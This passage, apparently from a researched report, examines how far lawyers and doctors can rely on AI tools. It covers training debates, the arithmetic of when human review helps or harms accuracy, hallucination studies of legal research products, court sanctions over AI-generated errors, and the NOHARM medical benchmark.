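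Robert Chesney, dean of the University of Texas law school, also wants students to do the hard work themselves first, but his school gives them licences for legal AI tools (Bloomberg Government, *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026).

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that medical trainees should perhaps not have full access to AI tools in clinical care until they reach basic competence. The paper draws this lesson from aviation, where some younger pilots came to depend on the autopilot and the magenta line on their displays, and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. Ong and colleagues worry less about young doctors losing skills than about *never-skilling*, or never acquiring them.

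Nan Liu, who studies the responsible use of AI, and his team think never-skilling can happen in three ways, according to Cottingham (2026). Students may let the AI supply answers and never learn to reason, fail to learn when to trust it and when to check it, or stop noticing their own uncertainty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recommends teaching students how diseases work in the body before teaching them pattern recognition, because they need that knowledge to see when a chatbot's diagnosis is physiologically implausible.

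All this is still mostly a prediction. Monnerat points out in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that nobody has direct causal evidence from clinical trainees, and trials with law students have given conflicting results.

Opponents think beginners need practice with AI most of all. Donald Tobin, a former dean of Maryland's law school, and his research assistant Samuel Irwin argue in JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson* (2026) that students can't learn to evaluate AI output by avoiding it. They want students to make their first mistakes in class, where only a grade is at stake, rather than on a client's case. *Not Replaced, but Reinvented* compares banning AI from medical school to avoiding bedside ultrasound for fear that students won't learn to use a stethoscope.

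Tobin and Irwin add that the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned over AI errors all trained without AI. This shows that unaided training isn't enough, but it doesn't show that students can do without it. Schwartz, for example, knew how to look up a case but failed to act when he couldn't find it.

The two sides disagree less than the word "ban" suggests. Tobin and Irwin accept AI-free exams and first drafts, and Hoofnagle accepts courses on AI. They disagree mainly about the default rule and how long it should last. Hoofnagle's argument is about learning the basics, "particularly" in the first year, but Berkeley's rule covers all three years. Legaltech Monitor reasonably objects that the argument doesn't justify a rule that lasts that long. Columbia Law School's *AI Policy* has instead become more permissive. Since August 2026, it has let students use AI for research and to test their arguments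 unless the instructor objects, but not in exams or to do the analysis that an assignment is meant to assess.

### What the view predicts

If Yuvaraj is right, lawyers who check everything properly will take about as long over research and other core work with a chatbot as without one, and will save time mainly on low-stakes tasks. Studies may still report large savings in core work if they measure time only until the draft is finished, or if participants check too little to catch the errors. On this view, better tools won't help much, because lawyers will trust them with more important work and then have to check it more thoroughly. The hypothesis fails for any core task that lawyers can complete and check much faster with a chatbot without letting through more errors or omissions than before.

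If the educators are right, students who use a chatbot before they can do a task will later do it worse on their own, and miss more of a chatbot's errors, than students who first learned the task unaided. Tobin and Irwin would expect students who practise criticising AI drafts from the start to catch more errors. A trial to settle the question would have to give both groups the same hours of study, then set each a task without AI and a flawed AI draft to correct.

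## The view that reliance should follow measured performance

Supporters of the first two views assume that a professional's check improves the result, however much time or money it takes. Supporters of the third view would measure whether it does. They would test the chatbot and the professional on the same task, then require close human review if the professional did better and little if the chatbot did.

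Doctors already rely on some machines because their accuracy has been measured. A doctor who receives a potassium level from the hospital laboratory doesn't repeat the analysis by hand, because the laboratory regularly tests its machines on samples with known values and she would probably do worse herself. Checking reliable work also leaves less time for checking other work. A lawyer who spends an hour rereading contract summaries that are nearly always right has an hour less for a research memorandum that is more likely to contain errors.

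Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) built a framework for doctors in which reliance follows measured performance. They advise doctors to trust the AI, with light review, on tasks where it outperforms them, and to scrutinize its work where it performs worse. They advise collaboration where doctors and the AI tend to make different errors, since each can correct the other. A doctor might therefore rely on a chatbot for one part of a patient's care and check its advice line by line for another.

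Some evidence supports combining human and AI judgment. *Hybrid intelligence outpaces autonomous AI in healthcare* describes a comparison in which doctors became more accurate after reading a model's list of possible diagnoses, and the models became more accurate when given the doctors' lists.

### When review helps and when it harms

Suppose a system is right in 92 of 100 cases. A reviewer overturns 10% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study.) The reviewer spoils 9.2 right answers and repairs 2.4 of the 8 wrong ones, so the number of right answers falls:

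$$92 - 9.2 + 2.4 = 85.2$$

This reviewer has some skill, since he is three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. He still does harm because 92 of the answers are right and only 8 are wrong, so he spoils more answers than he repairs.

More generally, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *o* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns and *r* the share of its wrong answers that he repairs. The pair's accuracy is then

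$$a - o\,a + r\,(1-a)$$

and review improves accuracy only if

$$r\,(1-a) > o\,a$$

The same reviewer can therefore help with a weak system and do harm with a strong one:

| System alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | System with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0% |
| 92% | 9.2 | 2.4 | 85.2% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 88.8% |

His break-even point is *r*/(*r* + *o*), or 75%. If a system is right 92% of the time and he still repairs 30% of its errors, his review improves accuracy only if he overturns fewer than 2.6% of its right answers. In practice the two rates probably move together, because a reviewer who comes to trust a system will overturn fewer right answers but will probably also miss more wrong ones.

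The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues produced real figures close to these. Their counts imply that CORA, the retrieval system, was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. With its help, the physicians were right in 82.6%, which was better than they did unaided but worse than CORA alone. They were wrong in 10.4% of the cases where CORA was right, and right in 33.7% of the cases where it was wrong. CORA's answer and the physician's own were both wrong in only 44 cases, so always choosing the better of the two would have given 94.0% accuracy. The physicians could therefore have improved on CORA's accuracy if they had known when to overrule it.

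The overturn rate also depends on the kind of check. A lawyer who looks up a citation in an official database will hardly ever reject a real case by mistake, so her check improves the result even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. Courts therefore have no reason, on this arithmetic, to stop requiring such checks, although they take time. The arithmetic is an argument against reviews in which a doctor or lawyer rejects an answer because her own judgment disagrees with it.

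### The prediction that doctors will make AI decisions worse

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who steps in to correct it will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work without doctors in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

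Emanuel is a physician and a former White House health policy adviser. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and has a stake in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Both Khoslas stand to gain if regulators accept the argument. Vinay Prasad, a physician who commented on the essay, thought its central claim "absolutely possible". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), said physicians have to stay in the loop "as it is today", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

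The essay gives two reasons why doctors might do harm. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI, which would make their corrections worse over time.

The main evidence for this view is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Pairing people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than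 people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure supports the essay less strongly than it appears to. The better performer was sometimes the human, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing a human reviewer when the AI performs better. The experiments covered many kinds of work, and their results varied widely. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that asking a doctor to check a finished answer may be a poor use of her skills. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

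The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. If the result holds, the doctors' involvement took time without improving accuracy, though this does not mean that it reduced accuracy.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI classifier for heart sounds and cut its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They were less accurate than the classifier at the start, but they still got more than half the answers right when every suggestion was wrong. The classifier isn't a chatbot and few tools fail that completely, but a reviewer who lowers accuracy when a system is working normally may still be worth having in case it fails.

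### Objections and replies

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from written cases or actors playing patients. In one comparison the essay cites, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on 302 of those cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that results like these don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. The physician Sumant Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on a measurable step doesn't necessarily help the patient. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Clinicians still made the decisions in that trial, so it didn't test how the AI would do alone.

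Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply with a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, and the doctors' own recommendations were worse even though they could see the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that these were virtual urgent care visits for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. The system also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the physicians who judged the recommendations weren't blinded. The study is decent evidence for relying on that system for a sore throat when its confidence is high, which is the kind of limited reliance this view supports, but it is poor evidence about the complicated patients for whom doctors most want help.

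Another objection is that a model's performance depends on the information it receives. Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book on medical AI, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone supplies "a curated set of facts", but says patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which a chatbot did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received the written case. In a reply that Wachter published on his own site, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One layperson turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the patient would not have made. They also cite a test in which expert physicians rated AMIE, a Google research system, favourably for drawing out patients'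 complaints in 97% of cases, against 50% for doctors.

They are right about the flaw in the Oxford study, but the patients in the AMIE test were actors. A real patient may be too embarrassed to mention his drinking or may forget a drug he takes. Similarly, a lawyer's client may not mention an email that would lose the case because he doesn't know it matters. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, so this isn't a permanent limit, but a test that supplies all the facts in advance can't show how well it asks them.

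Averages can also hide rare disasters. In the worked example, the reviewer lowers accuracy by 6.8 points, but he might repair fatal errors while introducing trivial ones. Let *H*ᵣ be the average harm of an error he repairs and *H*ₒ the average harm of one he introduces. Review then reduces harm if

$$r\,(1-a)\,H_r > o\,a\,H_o$$

With the figures above, the errors he repairs have to be more than 3.8 times as harmful as those he introduces. That could easily be true of a doctor who accepts most answers and intervenes only when a dose is dangerous. Supporters can accept this and measure severity as well as accuracy, as the medical test NOHARM does. But severe errors are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate. Even if a tester finds none in 3,000 representative cases, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a test with 100 cases is far too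 small to estimate a rate that low.

The last objection would remain even if the AI were more accurate. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary in which Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that someone must answer for a decision, and that this accountability is meaningful only if that person has thought about the decision and has a stake in the result. Rodman also co-wrote the framework that advises trusting AI where it does better. The two positions are compatible because the commentary is mainly about choosing treatment. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments, so there may be no correct answer to score the AI against.

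Supporters can reply that a company or hospital could be held responsible for an unreviewed decision, as a hospital already is for its laboratory's work. They can also question how much a human reviewer adds. The legal scholar Michelle Mello asks whether it is fair to sue a doctor over an AI that she had learned to trust and that was right the last 20 times, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). If the doctor had no realistic chance of catching the error, her approval does little to protect the patient, though it gives the patient someone to sue. These arguments are stronger for reading a scan than for deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery.

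### What a profession would have to measure

The AMA published a governance framework in October 2026 based on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function. A model state law drafted by the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would instead license the company as a health care provider. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) compares the two. Under the model law, a company could get a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state took more than 90 days to decide. Patients would then use the service before anyone independent had shown that it was good enough. No state has passed the law, and earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

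Nonalgorithmic calls for an independent measurement on patients like those who will use the service, with published results. The arithmetic suggests that a profession would also need the accuracy of the AI alone, the professional alone and the two together on the same cases, because a figure for the AI alone doesn't show whether review helps. It would need the overturn and repair rates, with errors graded by severity and omissions counted, and a record of what happened to the patients.

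The profession would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model and keep sampling cases in between. It couldn't rely on reviewers to report a decline, since only 12.5% of the physicians in the heart-sound study mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. With these checks in place, review could loosen in stages, as it does in Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, and tighten again if the error rate rose.

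Law has an older equivalent in document disclosure, where each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for those it must hand over. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan approved the use of software to sort them. Lawyers checked random samples, including documents the software had set aside as irrelevant, to estimate how many relevant documents it had missed.

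For chatbots, the closest equivalent in the rules discussed earlier is the American Bar Association's advice that a lawyer may check contract summaries less closely after a successful test on a sample. The lawyer runs that test herself, and the opinion specifies neither a sample size nor an acceptable error rate. Legal research would be harder to test than document sorting, because experienced lawyers can disagree about whether a memorandum is right, and losing a case doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. A profession could still measure how often a tool misses a controlling precedent that a panel of specialists had agreed on beforehand.

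## How often legal answers are wrong, and in what ways

The closest that law has come to such a measurement is a 2024 study in which Magesh and five co-authors, most of them at Stanford, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The two companies have long dominated the American market. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The products have changed since, but the errors found in the study still show how a tool that searches real legal sources can give wrong answers.

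### How retrieval fails

When a lawyer asks a question, the program typically converts it into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It compares this list with the lists for the documents in its collection, picks the closest matches and cuts them down to the passages the model uses to generate its answer. All the examples below come from the 2024 tests.

The search can find the wrong document, because documents with similar wording can be about different subjects. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a criminal law rule on mistakes of fact, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Sometimes a good search requires the legal analysis that the lawyer wanted help with. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss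 in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

A document on the right subject may no longer be good law. A judgment's wording does not change when a higher court overrules it, so the judgment still matches the question equally well. Lexis+ AI described a Californian rule that let police search a car for a driver's identity documents, and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that abolished the rule. A judgment can also be valid but apply to a different court, state or statute.

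Even when the model works from the right judgment, it can misreport what the court decided. Judgments set out both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts, and a losing argument can look like a holding. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in their creations in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. In several other answers, the tool stated the opposite of the holding.

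Finally, a citation may be missing or may not support the sentence next to it. Lexis+ AI explained one doctrine of equity by citing a case about a different doctrine with a similar name. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. The researchers suspected that the program added citations after generating the text and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safety feature left the claims that most needed checking without a link to their source.

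These risks add up. Suppose a tool gets each of the four steps right 95% of the time, regardless of how the others go. The whole answer is then sound only about 81% of the time:

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

The products had different weak points. The researchers compared the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it gave, and estimated how many of the hallucinated answers each cause had contributed to:

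| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply or was out of date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Going along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination can have several causes. The percentages for Lexis+ AI are based on only about 34 answers. A perfect search would have prevented at most a fifth of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, because the tool usually retrieved relevant material but then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

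### The Stanford results from 2024

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the tests, so they couldn't pick questions they already knew the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise; one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached somebody's solar panels.

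The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. To count as accurate, an answer had to be correct and cite valid sources for its main points. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer, didn't address the question or gave correct information without citations.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by in-house lawyers, was accurate on 19% and gave incomplete answers to 62%. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

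For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 without access to any legal database. It hallucinated more often than all three legal tools, so retrieval seemed to help. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess. The direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were also not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

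The scoring was harsh in one way and lenient in another. A single false statement made the whole answer a hallucination, which penalised long answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word but written 350 words, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{350/219} \approx 0.26$$

By this rough estimate, answer length accounts for about half of the gap between the two products. The extra errors in longer answers still matter, because a lawyer has to check the whole answer.

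The researchers marked an answer as correct if everything in it was true, even if it only partly addressed the question. An answer that left out an important precedent could still count as accurate.

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that it wasn't the company's main research product. According to LawNext, the company had repeatedly refused to give the researchers access to the main product, AI-Assisted Research, and did so only after the study came out. When the researchers ran the tests again in May 2024, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

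The companies also used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and LexisNexis's promise was true in the sense that its links led to real documents. The researchers point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations.

The researchers deliberately chose questions harder than a lawyer's usual ones and didn't claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, and 202 hard questions were enough to show that it hadn't. With that sample size, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw's tool.

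None of these figures describes a product on sale in December 2026. Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the tests. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, and developers have since released several better models. Thomson Reuters also launched a new product, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2025. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the study on the current Westlaw and Lexis tools and published the results, so their present error rates are unknown.

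### Errors that reach the courts

More recent evidence comes from court records. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database covers the United States best because American court records are easier to search. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

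Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In 50 consecutive entries from 9 to 23 January 2026, people representing themselves were responsible for 28, lawyers for 21 and a prosecutor for one. An invented case appeared in 47 entries, a misrepresented source in 17, a false quotation in 10 and an overturned case in two.

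This mix is very different from the one in the Stanford study, where outdated or inapplicable sources contributed to between 23% and 38% of each tool's hallucinations. Different users and tools may explain part of the contrast. Courts also find some errors more easily than others, because a clerk notices at once when a case can't be found, but an overruled case looks normal until somebody checks its history.

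The entries can't show which tools are safest, because only three of the 50 name a product. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had most often used chatbots, but the most popular tools would turn up most often even if they were no worse than the others.

Nor can anyone turn the count into an error rate. The number of detected cases *D* depends on at least four things:

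$$D = N \times e \times s \times d$$

Here *N* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *e* is the share of drafts that contain a hallucination, *s* is the share of those in which the error survives checking, and *d* is the share of surviving errors that a court notices and mentions in a decision. Suppose Charlotin finds 400 cases in a quarter. There could have been 100,000 filings, with hallucinations in 10% of drafts, 20% of those surviving checking, and courts noticing 20% of the survivors. There could also have been a million filings, with hallucinations in 2% of drafts, 10% of those surviving, and courts noticing the same 20%. Both scenarios produce the same count, although the share of drafts with hallucinations is five times higher in the first.

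The same problem affects the recent fall in cases. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, counted 239 cases by American lawyers in the database and wrote that such cases showed "no sign of abating". But Robert reports that Charlotin's quarterly totals then fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

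Better models are a plausible explanation, especially since AI use was probably still growing. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* found no steady improvement in ChatGPT. Lawyers may also be checking more, judges may have stopped remarking on a familiar problem, and Charlotin may still add more cases from recent months. Tools may also now invent fewer cases but still misreport real ones, errors that courts are less likely to notice.

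The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is an example. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case in Kentucky and was appealing against an increase in his sentence for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He used the same method for the reply brief. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

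All the authorities the court questioned were real, so a search like the one that exposed the fake cases in *Mata* and *Ayinde* would have found them. But three quotations didn't appear in the sources cited for them or, as far as the judges could tell, anywhere else. The briefs also misreported two precedents. They claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set an increase aside, but for a reason unrelated to Farris's appeal.

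Howe admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he hadn't checked the draft properly. In April 2026, the court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe, and that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

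CoCounsel, a specialist product from a major publisher, didn't prevent false quotations from reaching an appeals court. But one case can't show how often it makes such errors, and the court had only Howe's account of how he used it.

### Newer tests, task by task

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared practising lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) at finding legal authority. It asked 200 questions about American law and graded the answers on accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). All four tools scored higher than the lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, but they struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations. The lawyers still did better on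 issues that required more nuance (Scott, 2025).

The market leaders were missing from the results (*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). At least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. This doesn't undermine the result for ChatGPT, which did well without being designed specifically for legal work.

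Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a more recent test, covers current general models. Its 262 questions on American immigration law were written by experts and marked against expert criteria. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1%. Marking criteria can penalise missing points as well as false ones, so a score of 75.4% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers contained a false statement. But a lawyer who filed the best model's answers unchecked would often file something that an immigration specialist would want to correct or add to.

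Models score higher when the user supplies the text. Magesh says most of the tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, involve analysing material in the question, such as a contract clause. Claude Fable 5 had the best score on Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking on 1 October 2026, at 88.6%. The next two models were within 0.3 points of it and a model from February ranked fourth, so progress on this test seems to have slowed. Scores may be too high, because the tasks are public and developers may have trained their models on them.

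The two tests mark answers differently, so the gap between 75% and 89% doesn't directly measure how much a supplied document helps. We would expect a gap, though, because a tool that summarises a lease doesn't have to find sources or work out whether a later court has overruled them. The tool can still misread the lease, but the lawyer has the original to check against. Few of these tasks involve summarising a long file. Vals AI tested summaries by CoCounsel, Harvey and two other products in February 2025, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025), but that test is too old to show how those products perform now.

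There is less evidence about drafting. A trial with law students in Minnesota and Michigan provides evidence mainly about the time saved. A brief combines research, summary and argument, so it can contain every kind of error, and it contains many more statements than a short answer. If a tool gets 1% of statements wrong, independently of each other, a brief with 100 statements has a 63% chance of containing an error. A tool that does well on short questions can therefore produce drafts that usually need correcting.

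The models are probably best at explaining established doctrine. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 contract law professors to write short answers to questions that first-year students might ask in office hours. Two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could also consult the professors' casebook. In August 2025, the professors judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the model's answer in 75% of the pairs that set a model against a professor. All 16 chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues'.

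A preferred answer isn't necessarily correct. The professors had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, even if both were right or both were wrong. The models could win three times in four if every answer were correct but theirs were clearer, or if a fifth of all the answers were wrong. A professor might also prefer a full explanation with a small mistake to a correct but abrupt one. Longer answers won more often, although length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage.

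The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning, which is closer to a judgment of accuracy. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors'. Contract law professors can probably recognise a misstatement of first-year doctrine from memory, so this is good evidence that most of the models' explanations were sound. It's weaker evidence that the professors knew less than the models. They had been asked to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research, and the share of answers flagged ranged from 1% for one professor to nearly 40% for another.

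NotebookLM had the casebook but did no better than Gemini, even on questions the casebook answered. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the model's training already covered the subject well enough, or that long documents interfered with its answers. They also used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.4. It ranked all of them above the professors on average, but preferences don't prove accuracy, and a model's are weaker evidence of it than a professor's.

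Contract doctrine is also an easy subject for a language model, because so many textbooks and websites explain it. Local information is harder. Vals AI and its partner NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on everyday legal problems and found that they explained the law better than they referred people to local services. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referrals, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A student who asks what consideration means in contract law can therefore expect a better answer than a tenant who asks which local office can help stop an eviction.

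### A test that would settle the rate

To find out how often legal answers are wrong, researchers would need a random sample of the questions lawyers ask AI tools. The companies that sell the tools have records of these questions, but would have to remove clients' details before sharing them. The researchers would put the questions to the current version of each product, and to lawyers with their usual databases and amount of time. Specialists would then check every statement and open every citation, without knowing whether a lawyer or a product wrote the answer.

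The specialists would also need an agreed list of the authorities a good answer must mention, to catch the omissions that the Stanford study missed. They should separately report invented sources, misreported sources, misapplied rules and omissions, and publish every product's results whether or not its maker approves.

If the true error rate is about 5%, measuring it to within one percentage point at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly 1,800 answers per product, far more than 202 questions can provide. Specialists would have to mark the answers by hand, and the developers might release a new version before they finished. Testing a smaller set of fresh questions after each major release might be more useful than running a single large test.

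Court filings need a separate test, in which researchers could check the citations in a random sample instead of waiting for judges to notice the false ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar audit in science. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. For court filings, software could establish which cases exist, and lawyers could read a smaller sample to see whether the real cases support the arguments. This would show how many errors get past lawyers and into court, but not how many the tools made.

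## How often medical answers are wrong, and in what ways

Medicine already has a test, NOHARM, with a list agreed in advance of what a good answer must include. It can therefore detect omissions, which the Stanford study of legal tools mostly couldn't. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and measured how much harm a chatbot's advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. The first version appeared in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in July 2026.

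### How NOHARM grades harm

The questions come from electronic consultations in 2023 and 2024, in which a doctor describes a patient and a specialist replies in writing after reading the chart. Specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. In 61% of the cases they made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details, so the test cases are a little tidier than real consultations. The team also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

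To list what a chatbot might recommend, the team asked eight language models for good and bad advice on every case, then merged 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. The rating determines whether a chatbot should recommend the option and how much harm a mistake could do:

| Rating | Meaning | Mistake | Possible harm |
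|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should recommend | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Should recommend | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Should recommend | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | Should not recommend | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Should not recommend | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Should not recommend | Recommending it | Severe |

A mistake counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

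In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose as a slower infusion, with preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, although it sounds sensible and includes a warning that the next reaction could be worse.

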